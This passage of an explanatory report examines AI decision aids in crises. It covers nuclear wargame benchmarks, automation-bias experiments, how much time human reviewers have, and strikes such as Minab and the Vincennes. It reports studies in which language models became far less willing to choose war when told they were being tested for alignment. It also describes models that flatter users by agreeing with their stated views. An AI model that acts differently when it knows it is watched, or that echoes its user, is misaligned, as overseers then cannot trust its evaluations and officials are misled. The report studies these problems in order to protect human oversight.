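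In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in 76 crises that could turn nuclear. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of recommendations were for a nuclear threat or strike. In Payne's games, at least 41% of all choices were at the nuclear level. The comparison is rough because the crises differ and Payne's nuclear level includes milder signals, but it is a reason not to use models' behaviour in the games to predict what they would advise.

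The advice was also inconsistent. The researchers asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions.

A model may also answer differently when told that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, as a country's leader, to start a war. The average score was 21 on a scale from 0 to 100, but it fell to 7 when the prompt began with a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The score fell for all 20 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from 27 to almost zero.

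The added sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12. The sentence was unusually blunt, and the experiment does not show how models react to subtler signs of a test. But a ministry that finds its model restrained in an official safety test cannot assume that it will be as restrained in a wargame or in the minister's office.

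Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Payne published in February 2026 and expected newer versions to replace his three models shortly. By September, Chupilkin was testing GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer models may behave like the older ones, but researchers have to run the games again to find out.

Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide data about models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. They suspect that the models escalate partly because published work on nuclear strategy deals much more with threats and resolve than with ending a war or tolerating defeat. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training text.

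Payne agrees that simulations need calibrating against human reasoning, and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He still sees value in running thousands of games to explore when deterrence fails. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise suggests that AI could help leaders see where escalation tends to get out of control. This hope is reasonable if planners use the games to find overlooked dangers. To estimate how likely those dangers are, they would need evidence that the simulated leaders choose as real ones do, and the comparisons with human players do not provide it.

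### A procedure for simulated runs

Staff should first check what the rules reward by running a program that always picks the most forceful option. If it wins most games, escalation by a language model reflects the scoring more than the crisis. The rules should also allow a concession to bring benefits, as it can in real disputes, such as the neighbour's withdrawal or an ally's support.

They then play each option many times and change one assumption at a time. Suppose that the ministry wants to compare the joint warning with sending the brigades. An officer wonders whether it would matter if the neighbour had to send its reservists home on 8 April. Staff write two briefings for the neighbour's side that differ only in this date, and run each combination 50 times. These results are invented:

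| Set-up | Neighbour withdraws | Stays in place | Sends more troops | Crosses the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint warning, no date | 17 | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Joint warning, date | 15 | 22 | 10 | 3 |
| Two brigades, no date | 14 | 19 | 14 | 3 |
| Two brigades, date | 6 | 11 | 20 | 13 |

Staff should show the minister the full spread of outcomes, because an average would hide the fact that the brigades sometimes led to a withdrawal and sometimes to an invasion. Staff should also read a few games of each kind to find the turn at which the games diverged.

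With the brigades, the date raised the number of crossings from 3 to 13. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the date made no difference. With the warning, the change from 1 to 3 could easily be due to chance. Staff should repeat the runs with a model from another company, because a pattern that appears in only one model is probably specific to that model. They should also record each model's exact version and settings.

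Next, officers play the same game, with some of them taking the neighbour's side under the same briefing. These games can reveal moves that the model never makes, although there are too few of them to establish how often anything happens. For example, the officers playing the neighbour might offer to pull back if the ministry cancels an exercise of its own. If people regularly make such offers and the model never does, staff should not use the model to judge the joint warning. The warning can only work if the neighbour is able to back down, and a model that never concedes will make every peaceful option look futile.

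Finally, although 13 of the 50 games ended in invasion, nobody should tell the minister that sending the brigades carries a 26% risk of one. Running 5,000 games would measure the model's behaviour more precisely but add nothing to what the ministry knows about the neighbour. The forecasters should change their estimate only when they get evidence from the real world. Because of the games, however, the ministry now knows to ask whether the reservists have a date to go home, and the embassy may be able to answer.

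## How officials weigh a machine's advice

In the invented case, the minister now has a brief, a forecast, a table of options and notes on several simulated crises. How much these help or harm depends on how much the minister and officials trust them. Experiments can measure that trust, although most have used simpler tasks than a minister's.

### Measuring the effect of advice

In the standard experiment, a person records a judgement, receives advice, and then records a second judgement. The difference between the two shows roughly how much the advice influenced the person.

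When the judgements are numbers, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose an officer watches the railway videos and estimates that 40 tanks have arrived. Software estimates 80, and the officer settles on 60. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the officer ignores the software and 1 if the officer adopts its estimate. The measure becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first judgement. If the software had estimated 42 and the officer had settled on 45, the weight would be 2.5.

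Whether 0.5 is too much or too little depends on how accurate each side is. If the officer's typical error is *a*, the software's is *b*, and the errors are independent and not consistently too high or too low, the best weight is

*a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

If an officer's estimates are typically off by 20 tanks and the software's by 10, the officer should give the software's estimate a weight of 400 / 500, or 0.8. If the officer were typically off by 10 and the software by 20, the best weight for the software's estimate would be 0.2.

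An average weight also can't show whether people tell good advice from bad. One officer might move halfway towards every recommendation, while another adopts the good half and ignores the rest. Both would average 0.5. To distinguish these cases, researchers make some of the advice wrong. In yes-or-no tasks, they count how often people switch their answers.

### A little knowledge of AI

The largest experiment of this kind in a security setting had 9,000 participants, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as the shape of the tail. Each person did five practice rounds and then ten timed rounds. In most of the timed rounds, after the person answered, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" gave an identification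 that was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

People with the least background in AI switched answers after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better at judging when to rely on it.

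The switching rates alone don't establish this, because they count switches to both right and wrong answers. Better evidence comes from the people who did badly in practice, whose accuracy when using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But few participants were at the top of the scale, as only 25 answered both AI knowledge questions fully correctly.

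The participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to accept advice from an algorithm that has supposedly had "extensive testing and training". An experienced desk officer who switches to the algorithm's answer is more likely to be giving up a correct one.

Daily use of AI may not give someone more than a little knowledge of it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 82% of daily users in a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, these users got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for everyone surveyed. A ministry therefore shouldn't assume that its most frequent chatbot users are the best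 judges of a chatbot's output.

### West Point cadets and the public

Soldiers might rely on machines differently from civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

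The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's answer against the picture:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

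The adjusted rates in the last row are about twice as high as the raw ones because the raw percentages divide by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the AI was right. The adjusted rates use only the rounds with wrong advice. If these were exactly half, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 258 rounds (7.8%) and the public in 143 of 796 (18.0%). The adjusted rates differ slightly from these figures because they come from a statistical model that allows for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

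The 44.4% is easy to misread for the same reason. It is a share of all 516 rounds, not just those in which the AI's advice was right. If half the advice was right, the cadets would appear to have rejected about 89% of the right advice. That figure would also be misleading, because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept an answer that was already right had not rejected anything. The cadets would have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total, so the 516 must be nearly all of them.

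The cadets got 77% right in practice. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate, the AI's right advice confirmed what they already thought in about 199 of 258 rounds. In the other 59 or so, the advice could have corrected a mistake, but the cadets rejected it about 30 times. They would also have been right at first in about 199 of the rounds with wrong advice, and they followed the advice in 20 of those. By this rough estimate, the cadets refused about half of the helpful corrections and accepted about a tenth of the harmful ones. This suggests that they were better at resisting bad advice than at using good advice, though the estimate is uncertain because practice had no time limit.

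The comparison does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets had chosen a military career, fewer than half of those invited took part, and they were much better at the task before they received any advice. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots were far more familiar. The experiment also did not test the other form of automation bias, failing to act because the machine gave no warning. When no advice came, participants could not revise their answer.

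Identifying an aircraft also differs from advising a minister, because the picture of the aircraft contains the answer. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", but that it showed a way forward. That is a fair reading, and the results justify trying such training in a ministry and measuring whether it works.

### Distrust of machines

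Other military experiments have found more distrust than deference. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting system to test 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study.

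The result matters because many legal scholars assume that officers will simply approve whatever a machine recommends. But preferring a human source is a mistake only if that source is no more reliable than the machine. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes the participants who received explanations as more thoughtful, but more approvals do not necessarily mean better decisions. People who know that researchers are watching may also take more care than an operator with a long queue of cases.

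Senior officers' stated trust follows a similar pattern. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people rate profiles that differ in several features at once, so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each feature. Each officer rated nine imaginary military AI systems. The main effects on trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

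| Change in the profile | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest instead of lowest number of civilian deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control with a person | −0.09 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

The officers' trust in the system did not clearly change when allies or adversaries had also adopted it, which suggests that fear of falling behind did not make them more trusting.

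The officers read about a new technology that army forces use in a large war, though Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions. They also learned how many civilians had died, which nobody knows when the advice arrives. Their ratings don't show what they would do with a recommendation. The findings are a better guide to what senior officers will ask about a system than to how they will use it.

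### When the system declines to advise

An AI that sometimes declines to give advice could make an officer more or less willing to accept the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, using a series of personal finance decisions. One group had an AI that always gave advice. The other group had an AI that sometimes declined, and these participants knew that it would.

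People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice from the AI that sometimes declined to give any, while those who did not tended to accept less. The researchers think experts tire of comparing recommendations with their own views, so they are more willing to consider each one when there are fewer. Novices have to decide without help when the AI gives no recommendation.

The AI withheld advice at random, so the experiment separates the effect of its silence from any improvement in the advice. All the advice was sound, so it was good that experts accepted more of it, but the experiment did not test whether they would also accept more bad advice. In a ministry, the desk officer might welcome a system that stays silent when the evidence is weak, but a new colleague needs to know whom to ask instead.

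### Two assistants

An officer who doubts the ministry's system may ask a personal chatbot for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, studied this with 69 people on a university course, who played city managers and forecast figures such as the number of applications for a grant. They made a first forecast, saw recommendations labelled as coming from the city's AI system and from a personal AI, and then made a final forecast. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance.

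When people saw both recommendations, their final forecast on average gave 35% of the weight to their own first forecast, 37% to the city's system and 28% to the personal AI. If an officer first estimated a 30% chance of attack, the ministry's system forecast 50% and a chatbot forecast 20%, the same weights would produce a final forecast of about 35%.

This gives the people who run the ministry's system a reason to exaggerate. If they wanted the officer to end up at 50%, the system would have to state 92%. But if the officer never asked the chatbot, the exaggeration would take the officer well past 50%. Participants who saw only the city's system gave it a weight of 0.65, which would put the officer at about 70%.

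Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simple version of this tactic. They set the city's recommendation as far from the true answer as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. The average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the city's advice was unadjusted, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also had to know the true answer to set the recommendation, and a ministry would not know it. A ministry that distorted its estimates would ruin its forecasting record as well. It is simpler to ask officers which other assistants they used and what each one answered.

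Colleagues may differ greatly in how often they consult an AI adviser. In ten rounds, 69 participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. Twenty never obtained it, while three did so every time. Two officers could therefore enter the same meeting with different advice and not know it. If their assistants run on the same underlying model, agreement between the assistants is weaker evidence than it looks.

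### Flattery and persuasion

The assistants in these experiments gave the same advice whatever the user thought. But real language models often agree with the user, possibly because developers train them on people's ratings and people like agreement. If an officer writes "This looks like an exercise to me. Do you agree?", the model may restate the officer's opinion in better prose.

Suppose that the officer is 60% sure that the build-up is an exercise. The figures below are invented:

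| | Agrees when the officer is right | Agrees when the officer is wrong | Officer's confidence after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assistant | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Flattering assistant | 95% | 85% | 63% |

Agreement from the flattering assistant should hardly change the officer's mind, but disagreement would be much more informative and should lower the officer's confidence to 33%. Staff can check for flattery by giving the model each test case twice, once noting that the officer expects an attack and once noting that the officer expects an exercise. If the model's answer changes with the note, officers should keep their own views out of the prompt.

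Aircraft advice was also only a sentence or two long, whereas a language model can write a fluent page for either side. But even a short argument can be influential. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser in a command simulation. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians, with five options ranging from one extreme to the other. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human.

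The cadets then received the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer. The new advice changed the emphasis but added no facts about the situation. Some of the changes may have come from being asked the same question three times, which the study can't rule out because it had no comparison group that answered without advice. Still, the result is a reason for concern about briefings in which the minister hears one polished case and decides before anyone presents another.

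### Advice in a meeting

Ministers usually decide after a discussion, but all these experiments tested people one at a time. A group can catch one member's mistake, but it can also make a single piece of advice look like a consensus.

Suppose five officials put the chance of an attack at 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%, an average of 34%. Before they meet, each consults the same system, which gives an estimate of 70%, and moves halfway towards it. Their estimates are now 40%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 65%, an average of 52%. The gap between the highest and lowest has halved, so the officials appear to have converged, although they have gained only one new estimate. If they had instead kept their original estimates and given the system's the same weight as each of their own, the average would have been 40%.

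If staff have collected the estimates separately, as they should for any forecast, the chair can prevent this by displaying all six. Junior officials should speak before the minister, since they may be reluctant to contradict the minister's view when the machine's advice matches it.

Time pressure could make it harder for officials to reject an AI's advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers on the AI's advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds both hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from time pressure. In a crisis, a minister is likely to have both incomplete information and little time.

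### Passing uncertainty upwards

An estimate can also change before it reaches the minister. The forecasters write "30%", an official turns this into "a realistic possibility", and a private secretary shortens it to "possible attack". Each version is defensible, but the minister can no longer tell whether the estimate was 5%, 30% or 60%.

Intelligence agencies have long known that people can use the same phrase to mean different probabilities. In 1951, a US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

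The minister needs to know the basis for a probability as well as the number, because a 30% estimate based on ten comparable build-ups is more reliable than one a model produces from general news coverage. A useful entry in the brief might read: "There is a 30% chance of a crossing by 8 April. Three of ten similar build-ups ended in one. If field hospitals appeared, the chance would rise to about 46%." The minister would then know to watch for field hospitals.

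Accuracy figures need the same care. The invented warning system described earlier was right in 898 of 1,000 cases, so a supplier could truthfully call it 90% accurate. But when an alarm goes off, the minister needs to know that only 14% of the system's alarms were right. A system that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate on the same cases and would miss every attack.

### Working rules

Officials should write down a judgement before they see the machine's. The reasoning for this is good, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak. In the aircraft and forecasting experiments, every participant judged first, so there was no one to compare them with who hadn't. In Ming's small forecasting pilot, people who used a model to check a guess they had already made did worst. The first judgement is more useful if staff combine it with the machine's using a rule fixed in advance. Recording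 it also lets the ministry measure how much its officials rely on the system.

Officials should see the reasons for a recommendation, although the evidence for this is mixed. Giving details removed the Israeli participants' reluctance to rely on the system, but the published accounts do not establish that the participants made fewer mistakes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point to earlier research in which simplistic or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely. The best reasons to show officials are therefore those they can check, such as the cable or photograph behind a claim.

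Officials should also see how often the system has been wrong on similar questions. There is moderate evidence that military users respond to such information. The West Point cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been tested extensively, and 4.6% when it was still being tested. Comparable members of the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. But the cadets were responding to a label that had no connection with how often the advice was right, so a ministry should show officials error rates that it has measured itself.

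Someone should argue against the machine's recommendation before the minister decides. The cadets who changed their minds twice show that a counter-argument can undo the effect of advice, but not that it leads to better choices. It could just as easily lead a minister to reject a good recommendation. The minister should therefore receive the cases for and against together, at similar length and with the evidence for each. Whoever writes the case against should do so without the machine's advice.

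Training is also worth testing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends it alongside better design and procedures, based on case studies of Tesla's driver assistance, airliners and air defence. The cadets' results are consistent with that advice but do not prove it.

A ministry can get more relevant evidence by testing its own staff. It could prepare 40 past cases with checkable answers, half with right advice and half with wrong, and have officers judge each case before and after seeing the advice. It would then look only at cases where the advice contradicted an officer's first answer, and count how often officers accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. If officers randomly assigned to training accept more of the right advice than untrained officers, and no more of the wrong advice, the training is working.

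## Keeping the decision with an accountable person

Training can teach officials when to distrust a system, but they also need the chance to act on that distrust. If an aide brings the minister the computer's ranking of options at 9:55 and the allies expect an answer at 10:00, the system is formally only an adviser, but in practice the minister can do little except accept the ranking.

### More than a signature

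To make a real decision, a person needs time to read the recommendation, the reasons for it and the best objection to it. They also need information that does not come from the system. For example, calling the ambassador might reveal a mistake in the cables that can't be found by comparing a brief and a ranking that the same model wrote from those cables.

The person also needs the authority to refuse. Officials who must write a page to justify each refusal, but nothing to justify an approval, will soon approve almost everything. If reviewers have accepted several hundred recommendations in a row, either the system is excellent or the reviewers have stopped checking them. The office can find out which by slipping in a few recommendations it knows are wrong.

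Reviewers have to know the system's limits, including which checks it does not perform. Finally, one named person has to answer for the result. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon should designate such a person for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Naming someone achieves little without the other conditions, because a person with 30 seconds to decide and no power to refuse can only take the blame.

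Accountability also depends on a record of whether anyone used the system. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war, asked the US military about a man who died after American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A spokesperson replied that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

### How much time reviewers have

The average time for each review is simple to work out:

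minutes per review = (reviewers × hours × 60) / (recommendations × reviews of each)

Suppose that a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and that 20 reviewers each work 10 hours. Together they have 12,000 minutes, or 12 minutes per recommendation. If two people must review each recommendation, each reviewer has 6 minutes to spend on it. If meals, meetings and shift handovers take up a quarter of the day, these times fall to 9 and 4.5 minutes.

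A second reviewer does not always make the process safer. Say that one person with 12 minutes catches 80% of the bad recommendations. Two people with 6 minutes each will match that only if each catches at least

1 − √0.2 ≈ 0.55

or 55%, and only if their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers who consult the same out-of-date record will miss the same error.

An office can also plan its reviews around the time a proper check takes. If it takes half an hour, 20 reviewers can handle 400 recommendations a day, and 1,000 would require 50 reviewers. Without more reviewers, the office has to limit the number of recommendations or divide the time unequally. It could spend an hour on each of the 100 that could do the most harm, which would leave just under 7 minutes for each of the other 900. Someone has to choose those 100, and if the software does it, its mistakes will also determine which recommendations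 get the least scrutiny.

Such volumes are realistic in war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Palantir's Maven system, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the US campaign against Iran. A foreign ministry handling a border crisis has far fewer recommendations to review, but a five-minute deadline can harm that review as much as a long queue can.

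### The school at Minab

On that first day, 28 February 2026, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that Iranian officials say it killed more than 175 children and teachers. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of the news agency's reporting, gives a death toll of more than 150, including 123 children.

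Public evidence shows that the building was a school and looked like one. It had once been part of a neighbouring compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) reviewed satellite images showing that the watchtowers near the building were gone. The school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

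The US government has also openly described Maven's general role in the war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

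Almost everything known about how the school became a target comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. They said a preliminary inquiry had found US forces responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as military when it reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. According to The Decoder, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But the tool was not linked to the official target database, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its label.

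In September, Bloomberg reported more of the investigators' findings. According to ifeng's Chinese summary, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven, and some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

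According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three of CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, but that senior officials ignored them for "expediency".

The two accounts imply different remedies. If staff were waiting for a warning that Maven would never give, they needed to know what it did not check. If commanders saw warnings and carried on, more warnings would not have helped, and the military needed a rule that stopped a strike until someone had dealt with the alert. Both accounts could be true, since the alerts may have been in a different program or reached different people.

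AI's role in the Iran school strike is disputed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts behind the target lists. They thought the compound was probably on a list the military had built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have prevented the strike, so more automation might have saved the school.

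This does not contradict Bloomberg's account. Analysts could have left the wrong label on the list, and other staff could then have relied on the software to detect the error. Bloomberg's version deserves more weight because it came six months later and draws on the investigators' findings. But both versions reached the public through unnamed people who may have had reasons to shift the blame.

US doctrine also gives commanders the option of target vetting, a separate check on the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting before the strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

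The Pentagon has been slow to account for any of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN's reporting, says the inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to examine mistakes going back years. Central Command had meanwhile let only a few officers see what investigators learned in interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. In June, President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the elections on 3 November.

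Without a published inquiry, each organization involved can easily shift responsibility to another. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the label, Central Command chose to strike, and Palantir provided the software. Palantir's position is normal for a supplier, but it means someone in the government had to make sure the data were current. The public still does not know who had that job, or whether anyone did.

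### The Vincennes and Lavender

The targeting staff at Minab did not see the database that contained the warning sign. In an earlier disaster, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had the right data in front of them but still mistook an airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

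The ship's data tapes show that the plane climbed steadily and sent a civilian identification code throughout, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* lists the crew's belief that the plane was descending among the mistakes.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains why the crew gave the civilian code so little weight. Aegis, the ship's combat system, detected the code soon after take-off. But an operator had also picked up a military code from a plane on the ground and mistakenly matched it to the airliner. The officer coordinating air defence accepted the match because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both codes. To check, the officer had a sailor look through the flight schedule, but the sailor found no matching flight,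 partly because the room was dark, the schedule used another time zone and the airliner was late.

Aegis supplied the right signals but did not identify the plane as an airliner, so it would be too strong to say that the crew overrode a machine's correct identification. Crootof (2026) gives almost the opposite account in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, in which Aegis marked the plane with a fighter's icon and the crew deferred to it despite contrary evidence. The two accounts are compatible if the operator's mistaken match produced the icon. Press reports at the time, such as The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*, favour human error, because the inquiry had reportedly found that the radar worked and that its operators misread it.

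Neither always trusting the machine nor always trusting the crew would have prevented both disasters. A more useful lesson is that the default choice matters when nobody is sure. Admiral William Crowe, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane had not come to join the fight. The captain's default was therefore to fire. An office that uses a decision aid should settle in advance which choice applies if time runs out before anyone has checked the recommendation.

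The inquiry was also much faster than the one into Minab. Fogarty (1988) submitted *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* after 25 days, and Crowe endorsed it three weeks later. The inquiry did not lead to punishment; the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew, and a covering memo directed Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure.

Lavender is an Israeli system used in Gaza, and even the basic facts about human review of its output are in dispute. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database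 for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

Both sides agree that a person approved the strikes, but they disagree about what that person did before approving them. A single reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve 1,000 in under six hours. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target, what material they opened and how often they refused approval could settle the argument, but the public has not seen any.

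### What the rules cover

The main American rule on human control is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Maven is not a weapon in this sense, because it proposes a target and a person then orders a strike with a separate weapon.

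Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the directive leaves out decision aids, which can be just as dangerous as the systems it covers. In their view, a decision aid shapes the choice before the person sees it, but officials have overlooked these systems because they assume that advice leaves human judgement intact. They would extend the directive to decision aids, require legal reviews of them, and keep logs and the AI's written reasoning for auditors. The logs are more dependable than the written reasoning, which does not always match how the model reached its answer.

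Some members of Congress want a similar change. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon write or revise rules for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The rules would cover operational planning as well as target selection. William Bender, a retired general who favours oversight, warned that the hard part would be loosening the restrictions promptly as the technology improves. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Representative Rob Wittman, by contrast, is confident that a human is in the loop during strikes. But a human was also in the loop when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

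Even the wider rule would cover little of diplomacy. It might apply to a plan for sending two brigades to a border but not to the wording of a joint warning, even though a badly worded warning could also start a war.

International commitments are broader but weaker. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, applies to military AI in general but is not legally binding. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and resist automation bias. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to pursue an agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Almost any government could accept that principle, even one that gives its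 officials 20 seconds per decision, so the agreement will have more effect if it also specifies what reviewers must be able to do.

### Scope, data and human judgement

To question a system's advice well, a reviewer must know where the system tends to fail. CSET groups these limits under scope, data and human judgement. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the CSET work, gives examples of each.

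Scope means the tasks and settings for which someone has tested the system. Engineers can thoroughly test a program that only works out what a sniper can see from a given spot. But some companies have demonstrated a "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to drones. Its users will probably try it on untested tasks, partly because it converses like a colleague. Settings matter too, since software that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston might not find them in Germany.

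Probasco and colleagues want commanders to ask how the data were collected and how often they are updated. Asking how often the data were updated might have saved the school at Minab. But more data cannot answer every question. Thousands of tosses can show that a coin is fair, but they do not help anyone predict the next toss, and an enemy's next move is uncertain in a similar way. A Russian statement quoted in the paper expresses the hope that AI will eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation, but a minister should be suspicious of any supplier who promises that.

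The third limit concerns how people and the system work together. Besides the automation bias measured in laboratories, CSET warns of an organisational bias, in which managers may give a decision too little time and too few staff because a decision aid seems easy to use. Users may also read the answer they want into the system's output. Probasco and colleagues recall King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. A reviewer who asked which empire the oracle meant would have helped him more than a better oracle.

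CSET also recommends that each military unit appoint a responsible AI officer to teach colleagues about the system and report its failures to higher authority. A ministry could do the same, as long as this officer is not blamed for the minister's decisions.

### Whether speed makes approval meaningless

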